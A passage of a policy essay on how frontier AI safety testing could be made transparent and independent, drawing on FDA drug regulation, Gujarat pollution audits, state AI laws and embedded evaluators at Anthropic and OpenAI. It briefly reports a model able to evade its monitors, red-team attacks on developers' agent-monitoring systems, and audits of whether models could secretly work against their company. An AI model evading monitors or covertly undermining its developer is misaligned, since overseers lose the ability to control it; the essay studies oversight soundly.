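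The files the FDA released to the public also had gaps. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* drew on a request to the agency for everything it could release on six antidepressants. The reviews it sent lacked the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The sponsors had given the FDA these figures, but the agency hadn't passed them on.

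### Trial registration

In 2007 Congress made sponsors give the public something like the FDA's list. They must register most drug trials beyond Phase I on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must post summary results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the main outcome, though they can get extra time while a drug awaits approval. The registration deadline falls after the trial starts, but too early for anyone to know how it will turn out. The site keeps earlier versions of each entry, so readers can see whether a sponsor has switched the main outcome.

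The law greatly increased the reporting of results from trials that support new drug approvals. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examines trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results on the site for all 41 trials that the law covered, but for only 10 of the 101 that it didn't.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison on four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals had published all 15 as positive. Journals had accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47 percent), compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, an exaggeration of 0.05, half the 0.10 found for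 the older drugs.

One of the four drugs, vilazodone, accounted for much of the remaining selective reporting. The FDA's files contained seven trials of it, two positive and five negative, and journals had published only the two positive ones. For the two newest drugs, the team found no selective reporting. They thought the new rules had probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity had also made companies more careful, and four drugs are too few to separate the causes.

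Compliance is much worse outside the trials that support approvals. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) followed 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Sponsors had posted results for 64 percent of them, and on time for 41 percent. Companies did better than universities. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but Turner and colleagues (2022) cited a tracker that put uncollected fines at over $5 billion. A company that wants a drug approved has to satisfy the FDA anyway, while a university professor with an overdue trial needs nothing from the agency and has had little reason to fear a fine.

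Posted results may also disagree with published ones. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, checked Phase III trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74 percent of them. Many may be trivial, but readers can at least see them and ask about them.

### Approvals and rejections

When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish its review within 30 days. The published file includes the reviewers' assessments and a summary of any serious disagreements among them. For difficult cases, the agency can also call a public meeting of an advisory committee. Doctors, statisticians, consumer representatives and other members question the sponsor and often vote, as they did on natalizumab. The FDA doesn't have to follow their advice, but it then has to explain its decision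 to people who have heard the evidence.

For decades the FDA explained its rejections only to the sponsor, in a complete response letter that lists the faults preventing approval. Sponsors used to describe these letters to investors more or less as they liked. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, the press releases gave only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or about 14 percent.

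In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters in a single database, but all of them concerned drugs that the agency had since approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The FDA took a more important step that September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly.

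The promise lasted about seven months. In April 2026, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*, a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company that wanted notice before publication and ten days to object. The agency stopped publishing that month, then posted 14 more letters on July 10, Fierce Biotech reported. On November 12, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency seemed to have paused again.

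The FDA's legal basis for disclosure was weak from the start, because its own regulations treat even the existence of an unapproved application as confidential. The agency has proposed a rule to change that, and before he left, Makary asked Congress for explicit authority to disclose. An AI regulator would do better to get that authority in its founding statute, because otherwise its disclosure policy could depend on who runs it.

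The FDA also withholds manufacturing secrets, information that could identify patients, and most minutes of its meetings with sponsors. It doesn't routinely publish full trial reports, which can run to thousands of pages. The European Medicines Agency has published many such reports since 2016.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the first American law to make frontier developers publish how they handle catastrophic risk. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the results, and describes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.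 They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal deployment, but these summaries aren't made public.

The framework comes closest to a test plan because it commits the developer to risk categories and thresholds before a particular model exists. The developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous. Outsiders could challenge the release on these grounds only because OpenAI had published the framework.

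A framework is still much vaguer than a trial protocol. Trial sponsors have to name their main outcome, but a developer can promise to test whether its model helps with cyberattacks without saying which tests it will run, how many attempts the model will get or what score would count as alarming.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep, in their own files, records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds the same core in most state bills: a published safety framework, often redacted, plus risk assessment and mitigation. The European Union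 also requires disclosure, but mainly to a regulator, its AI Office.

| Item | Drug law | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan in advance | Public registry entry, naming the main outcome | General framework |
| All results | Summary results of most trials after Phase I | Summary of the developer's risk assessments |
| Methods | Protocol, analysis plan and FDA reviews | No fixed level of detail |
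| Reasons for the decision | FDA reviews of approved drugs; rejection letters intermittently since 2025 | No separate duty to justify release |

Neither law requires developers to register individual evaluations or publish the result of every one they run, and none of the federal proposals seems to either. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Leaving an alarming result out of a report might count as misleading, but the state would first have to learn of the result. That makes employee whistleblowers very important. SB 53 protects them, while CSIS notes that RAISE does not.

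Anthropic argues that SB 53 stops developers from quietly abandoning practices they had adopted voluntarily. It wants a federal law that requires system cards with test procedures and results. That would be an improvement, since developers have sometimes released models before documenting them. In 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to users about three weeks before it published a model card. But Anthropic's proposal would require a summary of the testing, so the developer would choose what to include.

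### How complete are system cards?

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual Stanford-led study of what AI companies disclose, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 index added questions and companies, so the lower average doesn't mean that every company disclosed less. The index covers much more than safety tests, including training data and the effects of models in use.

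*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers had published with their models and found that coverage of social harms was sparse and often superficial. Reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. The *2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and found that the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety results.

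These studies mostly cover documents from before SB 53 took effect, and the largest developers' cards are now far longer. Some contain unflattering findings. OpenAI, for instance, published the evidence that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, which a company that wanted only to reassure people would be unlikely to do.

But these studies, like the medical journals, can't show which tests went unreported. A researcher can check a system card against a checklist and note what is missing, but nobody outside the company has a full list of the tests the developer ran to compare it with. For that reason, nobody can yet carry out an AI equivalent of Turner's study.

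On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately entered 27 versions of its models before launching Llama 4. The site let companies choose which scores to publish. If a company tries many versions and publishes only the best score, luck alone will make that version look better than it is.

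Safety tests give AI developers the same opportunity. Suppose a model is dangerous, but any one version of a test has a 30 percent chance of missing the danger. If a developer tries five versions, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gives a reassuring result is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83 percent. A model card that reported only the reassuring result could still be accurate in every sentence. Nobody has shown that developers do this, but researchers showed how much drug companies did it only after getting the FDA's files.

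### Could developers register evaluations?

Developers test models constantly during training, sometimes thousands of times a day, and a public entry for each test would be useless. Drug law deals with a similar problem by exempting most Phase I trials from registration. An AI law could exempt exploratory tests and require developers to register only the tests they will use to justify a release. Each entry would state the capability being tested, the version of the model, the tools and number of attempts allowed, and the score that would trigger further safeguards.

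Developers would object that publishing the plan gives away the questions. They could publish a cryptographic fingerprint instead:

1. The developer writes the full plan and runs the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters.
2. It posts the string in a public register before testing begins. Nobody can work out the plan from the string.
3. After the tests it shows the plan to the public or to an approved reviewer, who runs the same program and checks that the strings match.

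If the developer has changed a single word of the plan, the revealed version won't match what was registered. A developer could still register ten plans and reveal only the most flattering one, so the register would have to number every entry and require an outcome for each, even if the outcome is only "abandoned" with an explanation.

Registration would still depend on developers entering the tests they run. A drug trial is hard to hide because hospitals, doctors and patients know about it, but a developer can test a model on its own computers without telling anyone. An AI regulator would need the right to inspect developers' computing logs, and penalties large enough to deter unregistered tests. The unpaid fines for overdue drug trials suggest that the regulator would also have to make sure it collected those penalties.

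### What developers have good reason to hide

Some results are dangerous to publish. A card that explained exactly which steps of making a pathogen a model had helped novices to complete would help people who want to make one. Readers can judge most of such a test without those steps if they know how many people took part, what help the comparison group had, how testers scored the work and how large the difference between the groups was. STREAM, a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk (McCaslin et al., 2025), follows roughly this principle and makes allowances for details that would be hazardous to publish.

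Leaked questions are a problem for AI tests but not for drug trials. If test questions and answers reach the internet, the next model may learn them during training, and its score will then be a less accurate measure of what it can do. Developers can publish a few sample questions, keep the rest private and release the full set once they stop using it. This makes the test harder to check while it is in use, so someone outside the company should see all of it.

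Protecting trade secrets is the weakest of the three reasons for withholding safety results, but it causes the most trouble in practice. In the petition against the FDA, the unnamed drug company claimed that one published letter had given competitors "a roadmap" to approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. That partly benefits the public. The FDA's *Complete Response Letters* page lists helping other developers avoid common mistakes among the reasons for publishing. A company that paid for a failed trial may understandably resent its competitors learning from it for free. An AI developer could feel the same about disclosing a safeguard that didn't work, though the disclosure would make its rivals' users safer.

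SB 53 already has a sensible rule on redaction. Developers may black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Unlike readers of the antidepressant literature, readers of these documents know that something is missing.

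The drawback is that the developer decides what to remove. At the FDA, the agency makes the redactions, and drug companies complain that they have too little say. This is better for the public but expensive. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner who had favoured publishing rejection letters, later said he dropped the idea because redacting them would take too many staff. An AI regulator could save work by making each developer file a public version with the full one, then examining only the deletions. It seems fair for the regulator to give the developer ten days' notice before restoring a deleted passage, as the drug company's petition suggested, but the developer shouldn't be able to block the change.

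Letting cleared reviewers read everything solves the problem of details too dangerous to publish, and an AI regulator would need such reviewers anyway. But the antidepressant trials show that their access can't replace publication.

### The classified benchmark

The executive order of June 2026 is the hardest case because the NSA's benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified. Outsiders can't examine the tasks or the scoring, and the order doesn't appear to require the agency to publish which models it has tested or how they scored.

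A useful cyber benchmark may have to be at least partly secret. Its tasks may involve software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or attack methods that the NSA uses. Publishing them would help the criminals the order is meant to stop, and would let developers train their models for the test.

The secrecy also causes problems. A developer can't tell how close its next model is to the threshold, or whether its rivals faced the same one. Researchers can't tell whether the benchmark is any good, and a bad test can stay in use for years if only its owners may look at it. These problems are limited for now because developers submit their models voluntarily. They would be much worse under the American AI Security Act, which would make the NSA's review compulsory.

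The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has dealt with a similar problem, stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants to test their guards. It keeps the weaknesses secret, but its public reports to Congress give the number of exercises and how often the defence fell short. The NSA could similarly publish information about its tests without telling attackers how to break into anything: the kinds of ability it tests, the number of tasks, the date of the last revision, how many models it has tested, how many qualified and, perhaps after a short delay, the names of those that qualified.

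For the rest, the government could appoint a few experts with security clearances to examine the benchmark and publish an opinion on whether it measures what it should and whether the NSA applies it evenly. These experts would have to come from outside the NSA and the AI companies, and be free to publish criticism. Developers' cleared staff should also be able to see the full results for their own models.

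Written reasons for a refusal are harder to handle. Judges can read classified evidence in private, so a developer could get some review, though it might have to argue against evidence it hasn't seen. The NSA could publish a short unclassified summary of its reasons, for example that the model completed an attack on a well-defended network without human help. If it published nothing, a court might still settle one company's case, but the next developer couldn't learn from it.

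## Who tests, who pays and who decides

Almost everyone in the debate about AI testing wants "independent" evaluators, but the word covers very different arrangements. One evaluator may take no money from the developer and still need its permission to publish. Another may publish whatever it likes but see only the files that the developer hands over. It is clearer to ask six separate questions:

1. Who chooses the evaluator?
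2. Who pays for the work?
3. Who controls access to the model and to the records about it?
4. Who may publish the findings?
5. Who decides on release?
6. What other business does the evaluator have with the company?

Drug sponsors run and pay for their own trials, though many people assume that somebody neutral does the testing. Judged only by who picks and pays the testers, drug trials are no more independent than OpenAI's tests of its own models. The independence of drug approval comes from what the FDA does around the trials.

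### How the FDA checks trials it doesn't run

Before a pivotal trial starts, the sponsor can ask the FDA to agree in writing to the trial's size, main outcome and method of analysis. The FDA aims to answer within 45 days. Once they agree, the sponsor can't quietly switch to an easier outcome, and the FDA can withdraw its agreement only if a serious scientific problem is found.

When the trial is over, FDA statisticians use the raw data on each patient to rerun the sponsor's analysis and try others. They might check whether the benefit disappears when they exclude one hospital with unusually good results, or whether the sponsor counted patients who dropped out in a way that makes the drug look better.

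FDA inspectors also visit some of the clinics and compare the sponsor's data with the patients' files. In the early 2000s, Aventis ran a safety trial of its antibiotic Ketek in about 24,000 people. Inspectors went to the Alabama doctor who had enrolled the most patients, more than 400, and found evidence of fraud. She later went to prison. But the FDA let its outside advisers discuss the trial in 2003 without telling them about the problem, so a good inspection doesn't guarantee that its findings will be used well. Inspections are also rare. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had visited about 1 percent of trial sites over six years.

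The FDA itself decides whether to approve a drug. Its reviewers can't own shares in drug companies, and they earn the same whichever way they decide.

An AI developer could therefore run most of its own tests under a system as independent as the FDA's. But somebody else would have to agree to the test plan, receive the full logs, rerun some of the tests, inspect the developer's computers and decide whether the model can be released. No outside body now does all of this for frontier models.

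### What sponsorship does to results

Even with these checks, it matters who pays for a study. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review in the Cochrane Library, combined the findings of 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

| Outcome | Industry-funded studies relative to others | 95 percent confidence interval |
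|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harm favour the product | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

By the first ratio, if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies would. The figure for harm comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show anything. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

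Some of the gap may be innocent, since companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. But the industry-funded studies did about as well as the others on most of the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who is getting the drug. Lundh and colleagues concluded that those checks can't explain the industry's better results. A company can pass those checks and still test its drug against too low a dose of a rival's, choose an outcome that its own drug is especially likely to improve, or leave its failed trials unpublished.

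An evaluator who only confirms that an AI developer ran its tests properly would miss a bias in the choice of tests, so evaluators need a say in what to test.

### Who pays the FDA?

Companies also pay for much of the FDA's own work. The agency reports that their fees cover about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. A sponsor pays more than $4 million to file an application that contains clinical data.

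The conflict of interest in having drug sponsors pay the FDA is less serious than it sounds, because a sponsor has much less leverage over the FDA than a client has over an auditor. The sponsor owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient agency.

The industry's influence is less direct. The fee law expires every five years, most recently renewed until September 2027, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the companies. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported with two colleagues that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the deadlines that the industry obtained in return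 for its fees, and an AI regulator could charge fees without agreeing to deadlines.

### Aducanumab and the regulator's own distance

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two identical Phase III trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. After adding later data, Biogen reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent more slowly than patients on placebo, but the other trial still showed no benefit.

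FDA staff worked closely with Biogen to make sense of the conflicting trial results. Two House committees later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the agency and the company in a year. In November 2020 the two gave the FDA's outside advisers a joint briefing document, which was unusual. The FDA's own statistician disagreed with the document's favourable reading. When asked whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten of the 11 advisers voted no and one was uncertain.

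The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2021 anyway, based on the drug's effect on brain plaque. Three advisers resigned. House investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities", and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

The FDA was still formally independent, since it had legal power over Biogen and the company's fee didn't depend on the result. But its staff seem to have lost their detachment by becoming Biogen's partners in rescuing the evidence. The FDA answered that it has to talk to companies often, which is true because early advice prevents useless trials. A sensible precaution would be to give the decision to officials who didn't help plan the application.

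### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make private auditors honest comes from pollution audits of factories in India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Even so, some evidently weren't taking all the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.

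The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator approved the changes under study and sat on the study team. About half the factories stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
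- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because very low ones would have looked odd. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to file a false report of this kind. Average pollution from the factories they audited then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to factories under the old system, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved.

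Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on factories that hadn't hired them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, back-checks would help less if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor more work, and random assignment would help less if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

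### What carries over to AI evaluators

A regulator could easily assign evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on all large developers. Random assignment would be harder to copy from Gujarat. Gujarat had dozens of auditing firms for a few hundred similar factories, but only a few organisations in the world can test a frontier model for biological risk. A regulator might therefore have to rotate two or three evaluators instead of drawing lots.

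There are so few frontier models that a regulator could afford to back-check every evaluation by having a second team repeat part of it. In Gujarat, each factory had a 20 percent chance of a back-check, so an auditor who falsified readings at ten factories would have had an 89 percent chance of facing at least one. An evaluator that reviews only three models a year could easily escape a check at that rate.

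The second team would have a harder job than the engineers. Competent engineers who measure the same chimney with the same instruments should get about the same reading, but competent teams may get very different performance from the same model because one is better at prompting it. The regulator could tell bad luck from dishonesty more easily by sometimes giving evaluators a model deliberately trained to have a dangerous behaviour and seeing who reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which the inspector's boss secretly changes something to see whether the inspector notices.

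Honest reports also mattered to factories in Gujarat, because the regulator often punished those it could prove had exceeded the pollution limit. Accurate reports about an AI model may change much less if nobody can act on them.

### Government institutes

The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests frontier models: CAISI, in the Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in Britain's science ministry. Both were called AI safety institutes until 2025.

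Taxpayers fund both institutes, so they don't compete for developers' business. But they depend on developers for access to models, and neither can block a model's release. CAISI has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the last three signed in May 2026. A company that disliked an institute's findings could be slower to share its next model.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts that CAISI is independent of the industry, since it calls itself the companies' "primary point of contact" in government. The concern is fair, but the description doesn't prove bias, because any tester has to be in contact with the companies whose models it tests. A government tester also faces pressure from the officials above it. CAISI's researchers reportedly thought well of Fable's safeguards while their own department was keeping the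 model from foreigners, and outsiders don't know whether the department took their view into account. A statute could help by letting the testing institute publish its technical findings without a minister's or secretary's approval.

### Nonprofit and commercial evaluators

Developers also invite private organisations to test their models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions of o3 to government institutes and to METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides which findings to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside teams apply their own methods, so they do have some freedom to choose the tests.

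METR, a nonprofit, is probably the best known of these evaluators. It began inside another research group, which warned before GPT-4's release that it couldn't reliably judge the model unless it could test the final version and train it further. The essay *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work for developers as informal and says the developers had given METR computing credits (free use of their models for research). These credits have monetary value, and METR would find it hard to work without them. But in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so losing one developer's goodwill shouldn't bankrupt it.

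Outside testers have found weaknesses that insiders missed. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. An evaluator from METR and another from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI that autumn, with a similar result.

Reviewing a developer's report is weaker than testing, because the reviewer starts with evidence the developer chose. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including an internal survey on how people used the models. METR marked where this evidence affected its own conclusions, but it didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to keep it out of the report.

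### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with roughly the same access as an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Until then, most outside evaluators had tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The tests also show little about a company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model that its staff are using.

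Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it. Anthropic and Accenture had set up a joint business group the previous December, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own part of the developer or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fee, but it stands to earn money from Anthropic's success, so it would be a strange choice for the only evaluator.

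METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on October 15, is much better. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues.

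Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites the agency's earlier report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less than METR but will be able to publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier for now. If Anthropic called all three kinds of work "independent evaluation", readers would have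 to check what each evaluator was allowed to see and publish.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank can't choose or remove its examiners, and their agency can punish it. The METR team is also smaller. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He would still rather have them there than not, which seems right.

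The FDA's experience with aducanumab suggests another risk, that people who share an office with a company's researchers for months may start to see the company's problems as their own. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests, though the Gujarat results suggest that good incentives can do a lot to counter this. METR could rotate its team and have somebody who has never worked at Anthropic review the conclusions.

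### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. Each evaluator gets the access it needs for an agreed project, not the general access of an employee.

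METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities only within that run. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to judge whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

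This rule guards against employees who are mistaken or repeating gossip, but it also lets OpenAI keep what they say out of the report by declining to confirm it. Evaluators embed partly to hear what isn't in the files. If an engineer says that her team skipped a test because of a deadline, her account may be the only evidence of it.

Goodfire has a different job. It studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is more like hiring a specialist than being inspected.

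### What laws and agreements require

Most of these arrangements exist because a developer agreed to them. Lawmakers have struggled to make outside evaluation compulsory. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required it, but fierce opposition led to the requirement's removal, according to CSIS. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, so both laws require only disclosure.

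Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, makes third-party evaluation compulsory and places obligations on evaluators as well as developers. This improves on California's law, under which a developer can comply by reporting that it used no third-party evaluator. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and if developers can choose and pay their own evaluators, the Illinois law may create a market for lenient ones.

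Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with the evaluators. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage, which would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing any audit required by state law, and given people a way to report misconduct by auditors. It wouldn't have required any audits itself. The two approaches might work better together, since a certifier that could lose its registration would risk more by being too lenient.

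The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models, but they may do it themselves. The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, also requires an external evaluation. According to CSIS, a developer is exempt from this requirement if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find a suitable outside evaluator.

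Each exemption has a reasonable purpose. Repeating a full evaluation for a small update would be wasteful, and developers can't hire evaluators who aren't available. But whether two models are similar is a matter of judgment, and the developer makes the argument. Because a shortage of evaluators frees developers from the duty, they also have little reason to help train or fund any. Industry thought even this limited duty went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped to write the Code, insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The EU has a fallback that American states lack. Its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and the Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses serious risks.

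Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Each also promises that a board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

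The external auditor's task is narrow. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common government auditor and no single method of testing. The document also doesn't provide for a public report.

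| Question | New drug | CAISI and UK AISI | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Accord auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Sponsor picks the trial doctors; the law gives the review to the FDA | Government and developer, by agreement | Anthropic | Anthropic | The company |
| Who pays? | Sponsor, for trials and most of the review | Taxpayers | METR's donors, apparently | Anthropic | Unspecified |
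| Who controls access? | FDA can demand data and inspect | Developer | Anthropic | Anthropic | The company |
| Who may publish? | FDA and sponsor | The institute, within its agreements | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Accenture, with fewer rights than METR | Unspecified |
| Who decides on release? | FDA | Developer | Anthropic | Anthropic | The company |
| Other business? | FDA staff can't own drug shares | Governments also buy AI from developers | Computing credits from developers | Joint business group | The Accord says only "independent" |

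METR comes closest to the FDA in publishing its findings, but it has nothing like the FDA's power over release. Even if METR produces an honest and alarming report about a model, Anthropic can still decide to sell it.

### Government testers or licensed private ones?

In early December 2026, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models was among the leading proposals in Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers who support this still have to decide whether officials or private organisations should run the evaluations. The FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers for the largest developers, and Amodei wants each developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator that publishes its review. The American AI Security Act would instead rely on the NSA.

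Supporters of private evaluators argue that government would struggle to hire enough experts to test models itself. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into industry, at salaries that universities can't match. Government pay scales can't match them either. A nonprofit or company can pay more, hire faster and drop an outdated test without going through a procurement process. Several evaluators would also use different methods, so one might catch a problem that another missed.

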